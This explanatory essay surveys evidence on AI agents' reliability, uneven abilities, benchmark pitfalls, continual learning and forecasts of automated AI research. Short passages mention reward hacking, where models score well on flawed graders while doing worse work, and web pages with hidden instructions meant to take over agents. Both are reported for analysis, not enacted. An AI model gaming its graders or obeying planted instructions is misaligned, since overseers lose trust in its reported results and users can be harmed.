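The success rate people need depends on how easily they can check the result. Suppose a user gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a person half an hour, and it gets eight right. The user doesn't know which two are wrong, so has to check all ten. If each check takes 5 minutes, checking everything and redoing the two failures takes 110 minutes, compared with 300 minutes without the agent. If each check takes 20 minutes, the total is 260 minutes, so the agent saves only 40.

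Delegating a three-hour task to an AI agent with a 46% chance of success saves 83 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if instructing the agent and checking its work take less time than that. Researchers can often test code by running it, which may be why they delegate tasks that agents fail more than half the time. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

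If LeCun's formula for accumulating errors is applied to minutes instead of steps, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute. The 50% horizon is 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, so the second should be about 32% of the first whatever the value of λ. METR's December 2025 estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reported, were 289 minutes and 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

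The larger gap suggests that failures depend on more than a task's length. If 16% of tasks, long or short, contain something a model always gets wrong, and the model has a constant failure rate on the rest, its 80% horizon is about 9% of its 50% horizon, as in METR's estimates. Other explanations would fit these two numbers, but two further results also point to large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always passed about a third of METR's two-hour tasks and always failed another third. Mineault and colleagues found a 4% success rate on tasks ten times as long as a model's 50% horizon, where a constant failure rate would give 0.1%.

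Still, the exact ratio is uncertain. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so solving a few more very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and shorten its estimated 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) attributes most of the later changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

Users can learn to avoid the kinds of task a model always fails at, so unpredictable failures are more troublesome. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues worked on measuring this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A reliable AI travel agent would book the same suitable flight when asked twice, cope with a reworded request, recognise when it is likely to be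 wrong, and avoid mistakes as serious as cancelling the whole trip.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of these qualities, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is better evidence than a gap between two horizons because they examined how agents fail, but the models predate the large gains of spring and summer 2026.

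Koc and colleagues' errands provide a more recent check on consistency. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. If the errands had been equally difficult and the outcomes random, it would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of them. It did so on 48.8%, so it mostly passed or failed the same errands each time, which makes it easier to learn what it can do.

### Paid work and finished software

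In two benchmarks, people judge how well models do tasks drawn from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in about 48% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for its GPT-5.4.

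This counts against the idea that models improve only where a program can grade them. But the tasks come with full instructions and the necessary files, and the models don't have to ask questions or respond to a client's changes. The score also isn't a pass rate, since an expert may prefer a model's report to a colleague's even if neither is good enough to send. It doesn't show how serious the mistakes are in the reports that lose, either.

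The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, is a more demanding test. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video production and game design, took people a median of more than eleven hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent when the index was released, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

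GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use economically valuable work and launched about a month apart, yet the best score at launch was 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, often involve video or three-dimensional models, and have to be acceptable as a whole. The 2.5% score is a good reason not to read a high GDPval score as the share of professional work that AI can do. But it predates the models of 2026, so it is poor evidence of what agents can do now.

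Another approach is to count finished products. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. One would expect a 30% rise in releases if AI removed about 23% of the work behind each one. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product.

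Downloads depend on both demand and quality. If programmers publish more apps for the same number of users, the average app will get fewer downloads even if it is no worse. The study is therefore strong evidence that the amount of code written overstates the gains, but weaker evidence that the additional software is useless.

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the time they save on individual tasks has become difficult to measure. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a poor measure of the benefit.

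Programmers in that trial misjudged their own speed, so researchers' enthusiasm for agents is also weak evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes an OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. Changes in behaviour are more convincing. OpenAI's September report says that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and that one team stopped holding them.

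OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown. The ideas still came mostly from people. According to Infobae, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, but some who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

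## How uneven abilities mislead both optimists and sceptics

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It also came last of the 15 models in a chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* showing scores on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. It got 8.9% right, while people get about 90%. An optimist could accurately cite the first result and a sceptic the second, and they would go wrong only if they treated their example as a measure of AI in general.

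### Measuring jaggedness

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers need relatively little computation for reasoning and a great deal for perception. The word "jagged" caught on as a description of AI's uneven abilities after a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4.

In one experiment, about half the participants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The other participants advised a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with it. The researchers had picked this second assignment because GPT-4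 did badly at it. The experiment therefore shows that relying on AI for the wrong task can lead people to more wrong answers, but not how often people rely on it that way.

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the average human score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people. They cap it at, for example, plus or minus 3, so that a few superhuman results don't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values:

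J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. J is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything. Their worked example compares two models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
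| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, Gemini became both more capable and smoother. But the example only illustrates the method, and the index can easily mislead. The competition has 15 questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, so its z could not have gone above 2.50. When one test is so close to its ceiling, almost any gain on the other makes a model look smoother. The human baselines also differ, because the mathematics scores are relative to people who qualified for a selective contest and the puzzle scores are relative to a much broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini's lead in mathematics and J would both be larger.

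### What an average can hide

Suppose an index averages scores from ten fields. Over a year, nine fields rise from 40 to 70 and the tenth rises from 20 to 22. The average rises from 38 to 65.2, which looks like rapid general progress, but people who work in the tenth field see almost none. The average would be the same if every field had gained 27.2 points, so it doesn't show how evenly the gains are spread.

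The average still supports a weaker conclusion, that at least five of the ten fields improved. The fields gained 272 points in total, and no score can exceed 100, so four fields could have contributed at most 260 points (80 from the one that started at 20 and 60 from each of three others). A large rise in an average can show that progress was fairly broad, but not which fields improved.

*PointerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can pick out exact positions on a screen, shows a real gap of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 77.7%, with 97.8% on the Sheets part, 82.0% on Pro and 53.4% on Text. Someone who bought the model for work like the Text tasks because of its average would be disappointed. But progress on Text had not stalled, since the score had almost quadrupled from GPT-5's 13.6%.

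### How one weak step hides progress

The opposite mistake is easy to make with jobs that have several steps. Suppose an agent gets four steps right 99% of the time and a fifth step right 30% of the time. If it needs all five, it completes the job

0.99⁴ × 0.30 = 0.29

or 29% of the time. Perfecting the four strong steps would add only about one percentage point, while doubling the success rate on the weak step would double the total to 58%. The multiplication assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but this hardly matters here. However the steps are related, the total has to be between 26% and 30%.

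Suppose that a year earlier the agent got each of the four strong steps right only 80% of the time. It would have completed the job 12% of the time. Its error rate on four of the five steps has since fallen by 95%, yet it still fails at the job seven times out of ten. A customer could fairly say that it can't do the job, but a sceptic would be wrong to conclude that the model had barely improved.

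If the success rate on the weak step rose to 95% a year later, the agent would complete the job 91% of the time. Optimists could mistake this for a leap in general ability, although the agent had improved at only that step.

Mollick, a Wharton School professor and one of the consulting experiment's researchers, argues in his December 2025 essay *The Shape of AI* that a single weakness can create such a bottleneck and keep people in a job even when AI does most of it better than they do. In reviews of medical research, for instance, an AI system may read and analyse the studies well but be unable to email a scientist for unpublished data. He also expects sudden gains when a laboratory fixes a bottleneck, as when better image generation made AI much more useful for producing slides.

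This explains how models can improve quickly while the jobs they can do alone change little. It is harder to use for prediction, because every failed job has a weakest step in hindsight. The explanation can only be tested if someone names that step in advance. Some jobs also have no single bottleneck. For example, GPT-5.5's failures at assembling shopping baskets came from all four checks it had to pass.

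An agent may still be useful when one weak step keeps it from automating a whole job. If a person takes over that step and gets it right 95% of the time, the person and the agent together complete the job 91% of the time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the handover takes.

### Clocks and household robots

ClockBench has 720 questions on 180 clock designs. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to determine whether a clock shows a valid time and then read it. Other questions require adding or subtracting time, turning a hand by a given angle or converting the time to another time zone.

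In Stanford HAI's chart, GPT-5 scored 11.1% with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 scored 15% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%. In January 2026, a critic could have pointed out that OpenAI's main model had gained only about four points since August. By March, that evidence was out of date. The comparison also left out GPT-5 Chat, another version of the same generation, which scored 32.8%.

Even so, 50.6% is a poor result for a task most people find routine. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

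There is indirect evidence about newer models from Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. They trained an image generator to draw clocks that show a requested time, then used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock-reading program to check the results. A clock passed if both hands were within six degrees of the right position, which is one minute for the minute hand. These are the shares that passed:

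| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised program | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

The specialised program rated the clocks equally accurate in both columns, so the language models probably misread many of the clocks in the second. Human readers passed 75.3% of a sample, so GPT-5.6 was close to them at times like quarter past three but apparently much worse at times like 3:22. Anyone who tested it only on the quarter-hours would overestimate it.

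The most quoted success rate for household robots, 12%, comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which software controlled simulated robots in simulated homes. The best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and achieved about 26% of the goals within them. Stanford HAI's list of highlights nevertheless calls these "real household tasks", and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats the phrase. Real homes are less predictable, so the same software would probably do worse there.

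Stanford HAI contrasts this with RLBench, on which the best score rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4%. RLBench is also a simulation, but it has 18 short tasks with 100 demonstrations of each. The contrast therefore reflects how long and hard the tasks are more than any difference between laboratories and homes. Machines also handle some physical tasks better than others. By late 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were making around 450,000 trips a week.

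### Who chooses the examples

Benchmark builders need tasks they can grade, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that its comparison of AI with human performance covers only such tasks. Companies then choose which results to advertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model with its near-perfect FrontierMath score, the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 results and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Scores this close to the maximum are good evidence of what a model has mastered, but they don't show its weaknesses.

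Critics, by contrast, select failures. Suppose a model succeeds 98% of the time on a wide range of requests. Someone who tries 200 of them can expect about four failures and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. A screenshot of one failure refutes the claim that the model never fails at such requests, but it doesn't show how often the model fails.

The choice of test can affect a score more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that GPT-4o scored 54.8% on an earlier Chinese dashboard test that included clocks and gauges. The same model scored 8.1% on ClockQA, a set of 62 clock images, and 5% on ClockBench.

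Small changes to a single test can have similar effects. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on eye-test charts pointed. In fast mode, GPT got 97.0% right and Gemini 43.0%. Grok got 64.1% in fast mode but 96.6% with reasoning enabled. Claude, accessed through its API, got 98.6% with full instructions and 50.1% with a shorter prompt. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore give Claude the same charts with different prompts and honestly report opposite results.

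Evidence of AI failures can also become outdated. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 puzzles among the more durable human advantages, citing a best AI score of 4.9% from 2025. But Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6% by February 2026, according to Stanford HAI. People had succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts.

Users see how AI performs only on the tasks they give it, and those tasks change as models improve. A programmer who delegates whatever a model gets right about 80% of the time will see about one failure in five every year, even as the tasks get harder. Someone who gave up on AI after it botched a travel booking in 2025 won't see any later improvement.

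The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives another reason why experience can be worse than the average suggests. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable at a pylon and least reliable in the middle of a gap. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long gaps, so the average gap underfoot is

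0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the ordinary average gap, but should refuse it based on the average gap a user meets. When the pylons are placed at random, as in Gans's full model, the second average is twice the first.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but the user still spends 80% of the walk on the longer gaps. Gans offers this as an explanation of why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

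Both results depend on Gans's assumptions. A benchmark made from a random sample of users' requests would weight the gaps as users do, and would give the right answer of 6.8 metres. If people mostly ask about subjects that the training data covers well, they will meet fewer weak spots than he predicts. Developers can also put new pylons where the gaps are longest. One extra pylon in the middle of each 8-metre gap would make the bridge much more even, with gaps of 2, 4 and 4 metres.

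### The objection that people are uneven too

It may seem unfair to hold an AI model's odd failures against it, since nobody concludes that a mathematician lacks intelligence because she can't cook. Morris and colleagues accept that everyone has strengths and weaknesses. Their index compares a model with a whole population, so a model with the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. Jaggedness in this sense means being uneven in an unfamiliar way, which isn't necessarily a defect, since people would look very jagged on a scale based on calculators.

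The objection is fair as a point about intelligence, but the practical problem remains. Employers know that someone who can audit a company's accounts can almost certainly read a clock, so they don't need to check. They couldn't safely infer the same about Claude Opus 4.6 from its 12-hour time horizon. People also tend to have some idea of their own limits. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models usually reported 80% to 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong, though current models may be better calibrated.

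Success at a whole job is more informative about general progress than failure is. An agent that completes 80% of its jobs must get every necessary step right at least 80% of the time, while one that completes 29% might be mediocre at every step or bad at just one. A rising success rate on whole jobs is therefore good evidence of ability at all of their parts, but a flat rate is only weak evidence that progress has stalled.

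Progress on a well-known failure, such as reading clocks, is weaker evidence of general progress than it seems, because a laboratory can train its models on that task once critics have publicised it. Improvement on many unpublicised tasks would be better evidence, especially if the evaluators chose the tasks before seeing any results and reported each field separately. METR's comparison of fields comes fairly close to this. METR found similar growth rates across the fields, which is a reason to believe that progress reached well beyond coding, but not that it reached work that nobody has found a way to grade.

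## Whether the weaker fields will catch up

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, that AI's unevenness may last. She pointed to work that is hard to check, depends on background that is hard to type into a model, takes place among people who want the AI to fail, or is partly physical.

Her example of missing background is a colleague who manages research grants and has to know which guidance documents are out of date, how several awkward websites work, and whom to ask for an exception. A programmer's code, by contrast, is already text that a model can read. An agent on the open web may also meet pages with hidden instructions meant to take it over, while a scientist can use AI in a laboratory where nobody is trying to mislead it. An event planner can do most of the job by computer, but will probably do it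 worse without walking through the venue.

Shopping has all four problems. A program can't easily check whether a buyer will be happy, the agent can't see background such as the buyer's wardrobe, sellers want the agent to spend more, and shoes need trying on. More training data would help with the first two problems. It would help less with the third, because sellers can change their tricks once agents recognise them, and hardly at all with the fourth.

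Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks and may be very disruptive before then. Her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. A weak field doesn't have to catch up to become useful. AI could, for example, become as good at computer use as it now is at software within the two to four years estimated earlier, even if the gap between the two fields never narrowed.

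The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a broader survey of what AI systems lack. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, drew on expert interviews, a workshop and published research to choose eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most cognitive work. A summary, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, pairs the main limitations with evidence that would show them easing:

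| Limitation | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Complex, messy settings | Success in field trials, such as running a small shop |
| Reliability | Fewer errors in long chains of reasoning and fewer invented facts |
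| Learning on the job | Models that adapt their own weights in real use |
| Original insight | AI-generated hypotheses that hold up, papers in leading journals |

Most of the experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis stands, this limitation is now much smaller in mathematics, where a program can check the result. The evidence for other fields is much weaker, since METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Field trials had also gone badly when AISI wrote its summary. In one, Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop, which made no profit. Toner recounts that Claude did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and that it sold metal cubes at a loss.

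AISI mostly interviewed people who think scaling up language models will be enough to automate most cognitive work. They may have overlooked obstacles that would require a different kind of system.

### Buying better environments

Companies can help a weak field by buying the practice material it lacks. In 2025, some people expected such purchases to cause a jump in overall AI progress. They argued that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning using poor environments, so good ones would produce much larger gains.

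Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thought better environments had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so companies would need further improvements just to stay on the existing trend. Each advance may feel like a breakthrough to people inside a company, but many such advances together produce a fairly steady trend. A company that puts more effort into environments also takes that effort away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

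Greenblatt still expected environments to matter. He calculated that $1 billion, a plausible combined budget for the leading companies, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. But he expected gradual improvement, partly because people would have to build many of them. He would have changed his mind if companies had so far got little value from good environments and these turned out to be a much better use of money than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence for that.

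His argument is about the overall pace, particularly in software, and doesn't cover how the gains are divided between fields. Suppose a company spends 80% of its environment budget on coding and 5% on shopping. Moving 15 percentage points from coding to shopping would quadruple the shopping budget and cut the coding budget by less than a fifth. Shopping agents might then improve much faster while the company's average pace stayed the same.

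A company would make that switch only if shopping offered a better return, and events in 2026 favoured coding, which pulled further ahead at the kind of work that was already easiest to train. In his 2025 post, Greenblatt extrapolated that by 2028 AI would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person years to decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected it to handle only tasks that take hours or days. The two forecasts cover somewhat different tasks, but that doesn't fully explain such a large change.

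### Environments built by AI

AI models could make practice material cheaper by building it themselves. Greenblatt expected this to help gradually, because models would assist human builders long before they could replace them. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of environment, so to build one mostly alone, a model might need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 24 hours of work. In 2025 he thought that was about three years away.

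An 80% horizon of 24 hours may come sooner on METR's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours in spring 2026. Reaching 24 would take about 2.6 doublings, so at four or five months each, it would happen in early to mid-2027. However, OpenAI's agents succeeded at building only 29% of the training and evaluation environments its researchers asked for, so METR's benchmark may make this work look easier than it is.

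An AI builder can also pass its misunderstandings to the models trained in its environments. As with incomplete rubrics, an agent can score well while ignoring whatever the builder left out. A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two graders that each miss 20% of faults independently will both miss only 4%, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 20%.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated AI system would improve at its own tests without improving at the work those tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As evidence, Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test made from real software projects. Coding has the best graders, so grading errors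 are probably more common in other fields.

Such graders can still be useful. Coding agents became much more helpful to programmers while companies were training them on automatic tests. A flawed grader can improve a model as long as better work usually scores higher. The risk is that the model becomes good enough to find the cases where worse work scores higher.

Forethought adds that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. For example, an AI model could plant a misleading clause in a contract and score another model on whether it finds the clause. The first model knows the answer because it planted the clause. This works well for faults the problem's creator can imagine, but it can't supply the information Reed thinks most simulations lack, which doesn't exist until real customers choose between real products.

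### Learning after deployment

Continual learning would let a model collect that information at work and gain lasting skills from it. In most current products, the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The model can adapt to its context, the text and other data it processes at one time, but it loses those adaptations when the session ends. Some products save notes and put them back into the context later.

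Notes work well for remembering that a customer has wide feet. They work less well for a skill such as judging from a few reviews whether a shoe will be too narrow, because people often can't write down how they make such a judgment. With continual learning, experience would change the agent's weights, so it would judge later shoes better without reading notes about earlier ones. There is no sharp line between what an agent can learn from notes and what requires changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights, and it did much better when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning.

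To learn this way, a system needs some sign of which actions worked, and it has to learn from few examples, since one workplace supplies far fewer than a training run. It also has to keep its old skills, but changing its weights to store something new can damage what they stored before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Someone also has to check each new version, because a model that changes every night could get worse without anyone noticing.

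Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AI could not automate most cognitive work without continual learning. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* also names continual learning and visual processing as the most substantial remaining challenges. It scored models on ten broad abilities, and the total rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5.

Several research groups published partial solutions in 2026. In October, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a model with a "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term memory while in use. During sleep, it moves this information into unused weights, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones, and then trains on examples it generates. When it learned several new languages in turn, it kept almost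 all of its ability in the earlier ones, while models trained with standard methods lost theirs.

Researchers at Georgia Tech tested whether models could learn invented news from 2030 to 2035, which could not have been in their training data. Their method, Synapse, uses a second model to write articles and questions about the events, then trains the first model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% for an alternative method. But the updated models were sometimes worse than a database search at giving exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane. Lasting changes to a model's weights may therefore supplement notes but not replace them.

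Another approach is to have a model edit weights directly, without a training program. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and a set of graded mathematics problems. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that three of the eight sessions in the main experiment produced an edit. The best raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two gained 4.0 points and a statistically insignificant 0.5, so the average gain over all eight sessions was about 1.4 points.

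Every session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and accumulating gains is the main purpose of continual learning. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The result was more striking in an earlier experiment at MIT, where GPT-6 Astra edited a small model and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* (2026) explains that the edit mostly stopped the small model from repeating itself without finishing its answers, and did not teach it any new mathematics.

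None of these experiments followed an agent through months of a job to see whether it improved. The start-up Trajectory sells a product that comes closer to learning on the job. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers collect feedback from their workplace software and use it to retrain open models under human supervision. One customer is Harvey, which trains models to analyse contracts. Investors have valued Trajectory at $300 million, which shows that they expect the method to work but is little evidence of how well it does.

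Deployment could supply a lot of shopping data even though few people use agents to buy things. Agents spent $20 million through Link over the Black Friday weekend, which would be about 400,000 purchases if they averaged $50 each. ShopSimulator's small model improved greatly after imitating only 6,000 successful attempts. But the purchase records belong to many different companies. Customers will also mostly delegate the purchases agents already handle well, so the records will contain the fewest examples of the kinds agents most need to practice.

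### Automating AI research first

In September 2026 Forethought published the most detailed argument that progress in the weaker fields can come later. It divides future progress into three phases. First, companies would scale up present methods until AI matches people at AI research, so that a company would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI would then rapidly improve its own software inside a data centre, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Finally, the improved systems would learn the jobs in the rest of the economy. Shopping agents would need little shopping data until this last phase, and by then they would learn from few examples.

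Forethought proposes developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as computer games, accounting software and old government IT systems. Researchers would keep working on the method until it transferred well. The plan relies on learning algorithms being more general than the networks they train. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, succeeded at both chess and Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was made for text but also works for images, sound and robot control.

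These examples are good evidence that one method can work in many fields, but weaker evidence that it will learn efficiently in all of them. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself to master chess, and millions more to master Go. Transformers needed huge collections of images to become good at recognising them. Forethought's better example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory from a few years of study. This shows that a broadly efficient learner is possible, but not that researchers could find one using only digital tasks.

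Reed doubts that they could. He argues that nobody can judge a continual-learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. He adds that even a huge improvement in sample efficiency is useless without samples, and he thinks most tasks have none. Forethought agrees that AI would need real-world data in the last phase. They disagree largely about how long that phase would take. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, whereas Reed expects putting AI into workplaces to be slow and expensive.

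Forethought also accepts that data shortages would slow the explosion itself. Today's models learned about the Transformer from the vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs people have written. If AI invents a replacement, it will have almost nothing to learn from except its own few papers. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". Better training data will also become harder to get once models surpass the best human experts, because companies will no longer be able to improve the data by paying people to demonstrate the work.

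It predicts that these problems will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. This depends on the slowdown staying about the same. If it compounds, so that the original times are multiplied by 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4, each advance takes about 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

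One reason to expect a steady handicap, given by Forethought, is that every new method appears before there are textbooks on it. The handicap could shrink as AI gets better at learning from its own writing, or grow if, for instance, each generation of AI learned from material made by the previous one and the errors accumulated. Nobody has measured how the handicap changes for AI systems that do their own research.

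Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. Patel and Han's results allow a rough check of that view. If their yearly gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from recipes multiply, data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Progress would then be about a third as fast if the data stopped improving. To keep progress above half its earlier pace, data would have to keep improving at about a quarter of its earlier rate. That seems achievable, although Patel and Han's results come from small models and may not hold for much larger ones.

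A shortage of computing power could be more serious. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often use a number called r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought says that some improvements work well only in larger training runs, so r might be half as large if training compute stopped growing. An r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought considers this quite plausible but counts it as a compute bottleneck, so its conclusion about data doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen.

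The plan also depends on the first phase, and Forethought accepts that a shortage of data on research taste could delay that phase. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research. This is the same slow, piecemeal work that automation was supposed to make unnecessary in other fields.

The best evidence against such a delay comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms for the next 12 months. But METR changed its assessment several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic can also study its own research far more closely than it can study how people shop.

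### What recent forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects something like Forethought's second phase very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

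AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the November revision. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, and they could not reach a firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

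Several methods for estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods mostly extrapolate from how much AI contributes to AI research and coding. They provide little evidence about how fast AI is learning other jobs, so the forecast for white-collar work needs a further assumption. For AI to automate all such work within months of automating research, its skills must transfer very well, or it must quickly find a better way to learn and get the data it needs.

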